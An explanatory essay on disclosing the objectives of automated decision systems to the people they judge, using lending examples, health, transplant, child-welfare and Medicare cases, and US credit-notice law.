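# Disclosing a deployed AI system's objectives to the people it makes decisions about

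## What a decision system's objective is and what notices say today

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a policy or a benefit. Most of this software uses a statistical model, which a developer fits to records of past cases. The model estimates something about a new applicant, and the organization acts on the estimate. Some organizations now use large language models to read applications and write assessments of them. When a decision goes against an applicant, the law sometimes entitles them to an explanation, which usually concerns their own circumstances, such as high debts or a short time in the job. The explanation seldom covers what the developer trained the system to achieve or what the organization hoped to gain by using it.

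Legal scholars call the person a system makes decisions about the decision subject. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply the term to anyone whose life a decision-making algorithm affects, including loan applicants and job candidates. The developer is the organization that builds or trains the system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it to make decisions about people. A large bank may be both, but the two are often separate. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, observe that the people who build the prediction and the people who act on it tend to work in different departments or companies. For example, a software firm might supply a score and bank managers decide what to do with it. This makes a disclosure rule harder to draft, because the developer knows what the model predicts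 and the deployer knows why it wants the prediction, but possibly nobody knows both.

Objective disclosure means telling the people a system makes decisions about, in whole or in part, what the system is for. Deployers often resist it because they fear gaming, which is changing one's behavior or data to get a favorable decision one does not merit. (Cofone and Strandburg do not count it as gaming when someone pays off a debt and so becomes a better risk.) But "what the system is for" is ambiguous. If a regulator asked a bank for the objective of its credit model, the bank could truthfully answer "to predict default", "to refuse anyone above 9% risk" or "to make money". These answers describe different layers of the objective, and if a disclosure rule does not specify the layer, the bank can choose which one to disclose.

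### Three layers of objective

The training objective is what the developer trained the model to predict or maximize. In a scoring model, which turns a person's data into a number such as a probability, the most important part of the objective is the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It stands in for what the deployer cares about, such as creditworthiness, which no database records directly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the usual substitute for creditworthiness, the probability of missing a payment. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives an example from hiring. An employer wants good sales staff, and perhaps has personable people in mind, but cannot measure that, so the developer trains a model to predict applicants' sales figures, which are easy to measure. A "good" employee then means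 one with high predicted sales.

The target a system predicts can differ from what the decision-maker wants to know. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for eight well-known systems. Upstart, a lending company, wants to assess creditworthiness but predicts repayment or future salary. Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for a program for people at high medical risk, predicts healthcare costs, which are a poor guide to need where some people have worse access to care. Velogica, a life insurance tool, predicts mortality or policy lapse. Lapse is a commercial outcome, so an applicant who assumed that the insurer was only estimating how long they would live could be mistaken.

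The decision rule turns a model's output into a decision. It consists of a cutoff and the cost weights behind it. If a model predicts that an applicant has a 12% chance of default, someone still has to decide what to do with applicants at 12%. The simplest rule, which Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call a single-threshold rule in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, applies one decision above a given score and another below it. Other rules are more elaborate. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) imagine one creditor that automatically rejects anyone whose likelihood of default exceeds 50%, and a local credit union that sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer, though they concede that real credit decisions do not usually work this way. The rule may also set a price. Upstart's predictions, for example, affect the interest rate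 as well as whether to make the loan.

Finally, the deployer goal is what the deployer wants from using the system, such as profit, fewer claims paid or fewer deaths. Selbst and Barocas point out that lenders with similar-looking scoring projects may have different goals. One may want every loan repaid, another may want the highest profit, and a third may want to find creditworthy people whom other lenders overlook. Mitchell and colleagues add that someone who objects to the overall goal will not accept a model that advances it well, whatever mathematical fairness tests the model passes.

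A deployer's goal can enter a system in more than one way. A lender that wants profit can keep a model that predicts default and move the cutoff for approval, or it can train a different model to predict profit directly. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) compares the two kinds of model on loans that individuals fund online. Default and poor returns mostly went together, but returns varied far more among defaulted loans than among the others, and some defaulted loans earned more than loans that did not default. A rule that required lenders to state only what their model predicts would reveal the profit goal of a lender that trained on profit but miss the same goal in a lender that moved its cutoff.

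A system's objective can also change while the system is being developed. Passi and Barocas describe a company, under the pseudonym CarCorp, that collects details of people with poor credit who need car finance and sells those details to dealers as leads. One of them spent six months with the parent firm's data science team. CarCorp wanted to stop dealers from taking their business elsewhere. That goal became a project to improve the "quality" of leads, and after some argument the staff agreed that a good lead was one a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their approval decisions, so the team had little data to train on. It turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads and only as ranges. According to market analysis and industry lore, a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became classifying people as above or below 500. For people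 near that line, accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project.

Depending on the month, an honest employee could have said the system was for keeping dealers, matching people to lenders, or guessing credit scores. This is one project at one firm, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects there. Anyone writing a disclosure rule probably has to say which version of the objective counts, and the natural choice is the one in force when the system made the decision.

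### A lending example

A lending example shows the difference between the layers. Suppose a lender has a model that accurately estimates each applicant's chance of default, so that about 12 in 100 of the applicants it puts at 12% do default. The lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default.

If *p* is the chance of default, the lender expects to gain $300 × (1 − *p*) and to lose $3,000 × *p*. The expected gain is larger when *p* is below 300/3,300, or about 9.1%. A lender whose only goal is the return on this loan (the "loan-only goal") therefore approves applicants below 9.1% and refuses those above it.

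Now suppose the lender also counts $400 in future business for each person who repays, which we will call the repeat-business goal. A repaid loan is then worth $700, a default still costs $3,000, and the cutoff becomes 700/3,700, or 18.9%.

| | Loan-only goal | Repeat-business goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a repaid loan | $300 | $700 |
| Loss on a default | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Approve if chance of default is below | 9.1% | 18.9% |
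| Expected result of lending to an applicant at 12% | −$96 | +$256 |
| Decision on that applicant | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 12% has the same income, debts and credit history in both columns. The model is also the same, including its target variable and the weight it gives each factor. The only differences are the lender's goal and the cutoff that follows from it.

Scantamburlo and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the profit on a repaid loan, β the loss on a default and γ what the lender could earn by putting the money to some other use, it should approve when the chance of repayment exceeds (β + γ)/(α + β). The example sets γ at zero. If the lender could make $50 elsewhere with the same money, the loan-only cutoff would tighten from 9.1% to 7.6%, again with no change in the applicant. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) handles the same issue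 by supposing that a lender who turns one customer away lends to another of average risk, so that the cost of refusing a good payer includes what the lender can expect to make or lose on the replacement. Mitchell and colleagues state the underlying result: as long as the score is a good estimate of the true probability, the best cutoff depends only on how the decision-maker values the possible outcomes. (The result needs some further assumptions, among them that one person's loan does not affect another's ability to repay.)

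In the example, the lender gives no weight under either goal to the harm that refusal does to the applicant. Mitchell and colleagues note that the standard ways of evaluating such systems treat the harm of a wrongly refused loan as equal for everyone, though losing a loan for education is not like losing one for a vacation home.

Changing the goal also changes the system's error profile, meaning its rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals, overall and by group. If 100 applicants each have a 12% chance of default, a lender with the loan-only goal refuses them all, including the 88 who would have repaid. A lender with the repeat-business goal approves them all, including the 12 who will default. Each decision is correct for that lender's goal, because the first lender avoids an expected loss of $9,600 and the second expects to gain $25,600.

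These figures are invented, but something similar has happened. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a high-cost UK lender that preferred to measure success by long-run profit but judged its loan examiners on short-run default. New applicants were assigned to examiners by blind rotation within each branch and nationality, which made it possible to estimate outcomes for applicants on the line between approval and refusal. Among these applicants, immigrants brought in £570 more long-run profit than native-born applicants, nearly four times as much, and older applicants brought in £347 more than younger ones. These gaps should not have existed if the examiners had been choosing for long-run profit. There was no sign of bias against either group on short-run default, the measure the lender used to judge the examiners.

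These were human examiners at one lender, but their choices closely matched a data-based rule for minimizing short-run default, so a model trained on that target would probably have turned away many of the same applicants. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that using machine-learning predictions of long-run profit for the borderline decisions would have earned the lender about 61% more per applicant and removed the bias.

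### Where the layers sit in a language model

Cofone and Strandburg count language models among decision systems whenever they produce "recommendations, assessments, or decisions as text" about people. These systems have the same layers, but the layers are in different places and different parties control them.

Suppose an employer has a language model read 400 job applications and choose 20 people to interview. The model's developer first trained it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjusted it with reward signals, which are numerical scores for the model's answers. The scores may come from human raters, another model or automatic checks, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also guide training with a behavior specification, a document that sets out how the model should act and which considerations take priority when they conflict.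 A few publish it, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec in 2024.

All of that is the training objective, and none of it concerns this job. Nor is there a target variable in the ordinary sense, since the developer never trained the model on which of the employer's past hires did well. (If the employer goes on to train the model further on its own hiring records, a target variable comes back, along with the usual questions about it.)

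The part of the objective specific to the job is in the deployer's instructions, which the employer has the model read with each application. The employer might list the required skills and tell the model to mark down long gaps in employment and give a score out of ten. These instructions contain much of the decision rule. The rest may be in ordinary software that selects the 20 highest scores, or in the judgment of a recruiter who reads the model's summaries.

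But the cost weights may not be written down anywhere. An instruction to "select strong candidates" doesn't specify how many good applicants the employer would give up to avoid one bad hire. The lender in the example had to give a numerical weight to each kind of mistake to get its 9.1%. An employer with a language model can skip that step, but the model's outputs will still trade one kind of mistake against the other at a rate nobody chose. Finding that rate requires running many test applications and counting the results. Cofone and Strandburg similarly say that error rates are easiest to compute for predictive models, and that systems which generate text need substitutes such as audits of accuracy or checks for a consistent lean in one direction.

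The deployer's goal is the same as before. The employer may want to reduce staff turnover or spend less on recruitment, and it may or may not mention this in the instructions.

The most informative thing to disclose differs between scoring models and language models. Knowing that a scoring model predicts missed payments is useful to a loan applicant, but a job applicant learns almost nothing from being told that a developer trained a language model to give answers that people rate highly and to follow a published specification. The same is true when the model helps a child with homework. The job applicant would learn far more from the employer's instructions to the model. If a rule designed for scoring models required each deployer to state what its model predicts, an employer using a language model could give an accurate answer that would be useless to the applicant.

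### Reasons, objectives and existing notices

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice, and similar notices cover some other unfavorable decisions, including employment decisions that rely on credit information. The notice must give the principal reasons for the decision, such as "length of employment" or "limited credit experience", which are typical entries on the regulators' sample form. Selbst and Barocas call this an outcome-based explanation because it describes the facts that were relevant to one decision but not the rules that made them relevant.

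The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. Selbst and Barocas class this as a logic-based explanation, which describes the reasoning behind a decision as well as the inputs. Newer rules in California and Colorado set their own disclosure requirements for automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

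When the loan-only lender refuses the applicant at 12%, it truthfully lists high debts relative to income and a short credit history in its notice of principal reasons. Those factors explain why the model estimated 12% for this applicant and 5% for another, but not why 12% was too high. A lender with the repeat-business goal would have seen the same debts and short credit history and made the loan.

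Both lenders refuse an applicant at 25%, and both can send the same letter. Nobody could tell from the letter which lender had which goal. A longer list of factors would not help, because the factors come from the model and the goal takes effect after the model has produced its estimate. Even with a complete copy of the model, the reader could not tell whether the cutoff was 9.1% or 18.9%.

A reason for a lending decision is a fact about the applicant that changed the system's estimate. The system's objective is the goal of its developer or deployer, which determines what the system estimates and how the estimate is used. An applicant can respond to a reason by paying down a debt or correcting an error in their file. They can usefully respond to an objective by going to a lender with a different goal or by arguing that the goal is a bad one.

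A notice may partly reflect the lender's goal if the lender trains its model to predict profit instead of default. The listed factors may then change, because the characteristics that predict profit differ somewhat from those that predict default. For example, a borrower who always repays early might score badly, because early repayment can mean less interest. But the notice would still not identify what the factors predicted, and most readers would presumably assume the lender expected them to default.

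An account of the logic could be more informative than a list of factors if it included the cutoff. From a cutoff of 9.1%, a reader can calculate that the lender treats a default as ten times as bad as a repaid loan is good; at 18.9%, the ratio is about 4.3. The ratio does not show how the lender arrived at it. A lender that placed no value on future business but lost only about $1,286 on each default would also arrive at 18.9%. Someone who wanted to know whether the lender was counting on their future business would need the lender to tell them.

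## Judging whether the affected person needs to know the objective

In the lending example, knowing the lender's goal would help the applicant at 12%, whom a lender with a different goal would approve, more than the one at 25%, whom both lenders refuse. Someone drafting a disclosure rule has to decide for a whole system at once, but can make the same comparison by asking two questions:

1. Would many of the people the system turned down have received a different decision if it had pursued the objective they would naturally assume?
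2. Could those people do anything with the correct information?

If a different objective would change the decisions and the affected person could do something about it, the objective belongs in the notice each person receives. If the decisions would change but the person could do nothing about it, the objective should be disclosed to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, a researcher or a patients' group. If the decisions would hardly change, the reasons for the decision are probably enough. Four systems in health care and child welfare show how hard it can be to tell which case applies.

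### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many US health systems run programs that give extra nursing help and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified anyone scoring above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

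At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and it did this about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so predicted cost understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including transport, the demands of work and distrust of the health system.

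To see how much the target mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on the same data and changed only what each one predicted. With total cost as the target, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. With avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, the share was 21.0%, and with flare-ups of chronic illness it was 26.7%. The developer later confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health and cost removed 84% of it. (The paper also gives a larger figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff.)

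The hospital's score predicted spending, but most patients would assume that a program for people with complex needs chose the sickest. Many of the choices would have been different if it had. It is less clear whether patients could have acted on knowing the objective. A patient told that they scored low because they had seen few specialists would presumably conclude that the hospital thought they were healthy. If they had skipped appointments because the clinic was two bus rides away, they would learn more from hearing that the score predicted spending, and could ask their doctor to put them forward for the program.

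But no patient could have seen the racial gap from their own score, and those the algorithm passed over may not have known it existed. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if enrollment had followed the score alone, and 26.9% if doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each level of the score.

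Researchers were able to find this problem because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. They contacted the developer only after finishing the analysis. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the published results did not name the algorithm or its developer, so a patient who read the study could not tell whether their own hospital was affected. It also would not have been easy to find a hospital whose algorithm had a different target. Cost was a reasonable target to consider because the program was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

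### Five years of survival as the measure of benefit

Since 2018 the UK has offered donor livers to adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer in order of a transplant benefit score. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation, calculates the score from 28 facts about the donor and the patient. An NHSBT paper on updating the method defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with that liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

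This sounds like a rule for saving as much life as possible, but it gives nobody credit for more than five years. A 30-year-old who might live another 40 years with a new liver gets no more credit for surviving than a 65-year-old who might live another ten. Researchers ran the score on patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, with synthetic data to fill in the rest, and got these medians:

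| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 days | 263 days |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard measures of severity. Both come close to the five-year maximum (about 1,826 days) after a transplant, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from how long they would survive without one.

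A good defense of this is that giving the liver to the older patient first may save a life, if younger patients really can wait longer. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also evened out across age groups. However, agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reports that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Some patients can safely wait, so a longer average wait is not unfair in itself. It would be unfair if the model overestimated how long younger patients can survive without a transplant, which is possible because the waiting-list data behind the predictions have biases and limited follow-up.

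A younger patient who heard that a liver had gone to someone with a higher score would probably assume that the other person was sicker or had more years to gain. The five-year limit can make both assumptions wrong, and a longer limit would probably change the order of the list. But one patient can do little with this knowledge. They can't join another list, though they could ask their doctors about a living donor. Otherwise the remedy is to argue for a different limit, which patients' groups and transplant doctors are better placed to do.

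The published criticism came from clinicians and researchers, while younger patients had trouble working out how the score treated age. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in *The Lancet* in 2023, called for algorithms whose basis patients and clinicians can clearly understand. The formula was not secret, but patients needed a plain statement that survival beyond the fifth year does not count.

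### Removal from home as a stand-in for abuse

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 the screener has had a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from public records about the family.

The first version of the Allegheny tool used two models. One predicted whether a court or agency would place the child outside the home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the first report. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) told the public that each child received two scores, but the screener saw only the highest score for anyone in the family. A score of 15 could therefore mean a high risk of placement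 outside the home or only a high chance of another report.

The county dropped the second model in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of the new version, gives several reasons. Families in custody disputes could score high because someone kept calling about the same issue. Black children were also most overrepresented at the reporting stage, and screeners often did not think the high-scoring cases needed investigation. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the second model added nothing to the first.

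Suppose a parent's former partner has made three reports during a custody dispute. If the county listed "three earlier reports" as a reason for investigating, most people would read it as evidence of danger. If the county also disclosed that the score predicted further reports, the parent could point out that all three came from one person with a motive. However, the screener decides soon after the call, usually before the parent could respond, so the disclosure would mainly help the parent deal with the investigator or the next report.

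In this case, officials and the researchers they hired found the problem, with help from the screeners. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) also credits an independent evaluation with contributing to the new version.

The new version predicts only court-ordered removal. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that there are "valid concerns" that such a model predicts how the authorities will respond rather than how much danger the child is in. They compared the scores with hospital visits and found that the odds of a visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after others. The figure was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children, so the score seems to track harm less well for Black children. They also looked at visits for cancer, which abuse does not cause, and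 found no clear link overall, but for non-Black children the odds were 1.68 times as high. This suggests that something other than abuse may explain part of the link with injuries.

The county describes what the score predicts in two different ways. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the score as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". A parent who reads only the web page would believe that the county had estimated the danger to their child. The difference matters most to families whom the authorities are quicker to take to court. A drafter could prevent this mismatch by requiring the notice to state the target variable exactly as the technical documentation defines it, with any plainer wording alongside.

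### Paying reviewers out of savings

The objective that matters may also be a contractor's and have nothing to do with what a model predicts. Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began requiring approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. In this pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), private companies use AI to help review the requests and earn a share of what Medicare saves. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites a legal power to test ways of reducing spending while preserving or improving the quality of care.

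Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, companies earn money for refusing requests but not for approving them. For each refusal, CMS takes the average that Medicare spends on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no such stake in the result.

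A request is refused because it does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria, which WISeR left unchanged. A patient told only that would not know that the reviewer earned money by refusing.

It is uncertain whether the incentive changes decisions. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the companies. A company is paid only once per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it loses the payment if the refusal is overturned. But in March 2026 CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson notes that the agency's letters do not show that patients lost care they needed.

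Some of these safeguards work only if somebody objects. A company that wrongly refuses a request earns nothing if the doctor resubmits it successfully, but keeps the payment if the patient gives up and no audit catches the mistake. A patient who knows how the reviewer earns money has more reason to object, and objecting is fairly easy, since doctors can resubmit as often as they like or ask to discuss the case with a clinician. This is a good reason to put the payment terms in the refusal letter even before anyone knows whether they affect decisions.

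The letter should probably mention the doctor's interest as well. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) is highly critical of WISeR but acknowledges that this payment method can encourage doctors to order more services. A patient who learned only about the reviewer's incentive might assume that the doctor had none.

CMS published the incentive itself. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that physician groups and members of Congress objected to it after the announcement. Officials identified many of the later problems in running the program, some through complaints from doctors and hospitals. The public learned the details because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF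 Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 new pages in October. One of the letters concerns the Arizona company, Zyter, which had sent no decision letters to patients or providers by late February, so a disclosure in those letters would not have reached them.

WISeR was still running in early December 2026. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted down a repeal in July, along party lines. The temporary spending law that left the program in place expires on December 11. The pilot is small so far. KFF counts about 207,500 people in the six states who used one of the affected services in 2024, but CMS may add services and regions.

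### The case for disclosure

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who read an explanation of a model usually rely on intuition to judge whether the model is justified. For example, readers accept "high debts" as a reason for refusing a loan because they already believe that debt leads to default. Intuition is little help when a model relies on a real pattern that nobody expected, and machine learning is used largely to find such patterns. A more detailed explanation does not solve this, because it describes the model's rules without showing why they are the right ones. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected, and to give others access to the documents. In the health program, such a document might have recorded why the developer chose total cost over avoidable cost or illness.

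Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make a related argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who turns down a job applicant may not know, or may not admit, what they were looking for. Someone who builds a model has to specify an outcome for it to predict, and others can inspect that choice, provided the law requires the builder to keep and produce records. In the health study, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues could change the target and count how many patients were affected, an experiment that nobody can run on a doctor's judgment.

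Showing the objective to a court or an expert could satisfy both arguments. In *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021), however, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò argue that the public should be able to learn a system's goal, how its designers translated that goal into something a machine can optimize, and how well the system achieves it. Allegheny County has come fairly close by publishing its system's target, the system's accuracy for Black and non-Black children, and a comparison with hospital records. But the county's web page leaves out how harm was translated into court-ordered removal.

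Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) is the most directly concerned with the affected person. Vredenburgh argues that people need to be capable of "informed self-advocacy", which roughly means representing their own interests to institutions that have power over them. They need to understand the rules before a decision so that they can plan, and after it so that they can challenge mistakes and hold someone responsible. Both are hard without knowing what the rules are for. The argument seems strongest where people cannot go elsewhere, as with Medicare or a county child welfare office, whereas someone refused a loan can try another lender.

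### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale (2018) warn in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a right to an explanation can give people the illusion of a remedy without improving anything. They call this the "transparency fallacy" and compare it to online privacy policies, which people accept without reading and which mainly serve to validate what the company does.

They are pessimistic about a right to an explanation for several reasons. It puts the work of challenging bad decisions on the people affected, and few ordinary people use their existing right to request their own data. Those who use it effectively are mostly journalists and insiders. An explanation may also not reveal unfairness, because most bias is unintended and may be visible only across many people's results. Explanations also tend to arrive after the harm.

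The four cases largely support this. It was mainly researchers, clinicians and officials who found the problems. Seeing the racial gap in the health program required comparing thousands of patients, and a parent in Allegheny County would learn about the score too late to influence the screener.

But the criticism applies less to objectives than to explanations of individual decisions. An objective is usually the same for everyone the system assesses, so the deployer can publish it once, before making any decisions, and nobody has to request it. A single journalist or patients' group can then read it on behalf of thousands of people. Publishing the objective also means that people don't need to coordinate to learn it. Edwards and Veale accept that many people using their rights together might show how a model behaves as a whole, but they doubt that people could coordinate this.

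Knowing the target also helps an investigator decide what to test. An investigator who was told that the health program's score predicts spending would immediately have reason to compare spending with illness, though they would still need the data. A long list of factors and weights would not have led them to the problem as quickly.

Another reply, which follows from Vredenburgh's argument, is that a Medicare patient who gets a wrong refusal reversed has benefited from the disclosure even if they never learn whether the reviewer refuses too many people. Edwards and Veale are right that such reversals do not fix the system, but each one matters to the person who needs the treatment.

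The comparison with privacy policies is harder to answer, because a lender that has disclosed its objective might claim that applicants knew what they were agreeing to, and a busy regulator might accept the disclosure in place of an investigation. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but put more effort into other tools, such as assessing a system's impact before anyone uses it. A disclosure rule can at least state that disclosing an objective does not make it lawful. It can also require deployers to publish the objective of every consequential system, and to include it in individual notices where the person can use it, as a Medicare patient can when their doctor is able to resubmit the request.

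## What US credit notices require and whether they could state the objective

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, so the refusal letter is an obvious place for a lender to state its objective. Two federal statutes govern the letter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for refusals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates companies that sell reports about people, such as credit bureaus, and anyone who acts on those reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which sets the detailed rules under the ECOA, and an official commentary on how lenders can comply.

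### What triggers a notice and what goes in it

The ECOA requires a notice after an "adverse action". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists the main kinds: refusing an application, closing an account, worsening the terms of an existing account and declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B does not count it as an adverse action when an applicant accepts a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan at a higher rate, or when a customer's terms get worse along with those of nearly everyone who holds the same kind of account. If a lender adopted a new profit goal and raised costs for a whole class of accounts, it would therefore not owe those customers reasons under the ECOA, even though the new goal would be the main explanation for the increase.

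A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It can include the reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be "specific" and include all the "principal" ones. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, for instance, must name the bankruptcy. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, suggests that more than four reasons would probably not help the applicant, but it does not set a number. A reason is specific if it matches what the lender considered, so a lender that looked only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

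Under Regulation B, a lender also cannot explain a refusal only by citing its "internal standards or policies" or by telling the applicant that they did not reach a qualifying score. Either statement would be true of almost everyone the lender refuses, so it would not help an applicant find a mistake in their file or improve their chances next time. The 9.1% cutoff in the lending example and the goal behind it are both internal standards, so a lender that disclosed only those would break the rule. It could add them to a proper list of reasons, since Regulation B sets a minimum, but it does not have to.

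Under the commentary, a lender also "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at their address too briefly. But the lender must name a factor even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, and the commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. An applicant who reads that phrase learns that their car's age counted against them, but not whether the car was too old or too new, or what the lender thought its age predicted.

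In its Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) reasoned that naming the exact factor may be even more important when the lender does not have to explain how the factor affected the decision. That is sensible, but an exact factor such as "age of automobile" can be accurate and still have more than one explanation. The lender may have treated an old car as a sign that the applicant was short of money and likely to default. Or, if its model predicted profit, the lender may have found that people with old cars seldom came back for another loan.

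### How lenders choose the reasons

Lenders that use scoring models usually generate the reasons with software. Each factor in the model has a standard phrase, called a reason code, and the software picks the codes for the factors that hurt the applicant most. This requires a comparison, because a factor can only lower someone's score relative to another applicant or group.

Under the commentary, a lender can compare the applicant either with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants. It then looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the group's average. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either comparison.

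The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a lender awards points on four factors and approves anyone with at least 180:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 55 | 25 | 48 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 58 | 33 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 45 | 5 | 62 | 22 |
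| Recent credit applications | 35 | 42 | 7 | 44 | 9 |
| Total | 130 | 182 | 52 | 212 | 82 |

In this invented example, people who just pass tend to make up for a short credit history with low debts. If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces debt and credit history, and the second produces credit history and time in the job. Both letters would comply, but the first would encourage the applicant to pay off a debt and the second to avoid changing jobs.

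The lender's goal can also affect the first comparison, because the goal determines the pass mark and so who just passes. The repeat-business lender in the earlier example would compare a refused applicant with riskier people than the loan-only lender would, so it might list different reasons.

Points systems are the easy case, because each factor contributes separately to the total. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance of default for a typical applicant, 7% for one with high debts, 6% for one who is new in their job, and 14% for one with both problems. The share of the extra nine percentage points due to the debts depends on which factor is added first. If the debts are added first, they account for two points and the new job for seven. If the new job is added first, it accounts for one point and the debts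 for eight. A common method, Shapley values, averages over every possible order and assigns five points to the debts and four to the job. This is a reasonable convention, but the points could be divided in other ways. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB warned that methods of explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

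A lender that meets the FCRA's notice requirements has not necessarily met the ECOA's. For example, if a lender refuses someone credit because their credit report shows overdue debts, the FCRA requires the lender to disclose that it used a report from an outside source, and the ECOA requires it to disclose that the overdue debts were the reason.

If the lender used a credit score, the FCRA notice must also include the score, its date, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The notice must mention the rights to a free report and to dispute errors in it. The CFPB does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the reasons the ECOA requires, presumably because the factors that lowered a credit bureau's score may not be the lender's reasons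 for refusing.

The score and its range give the applicant a little information about the model's output but none about the decision rule. Someone who learns that they scored 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 cannot tell whether the lender required 645 or 720.

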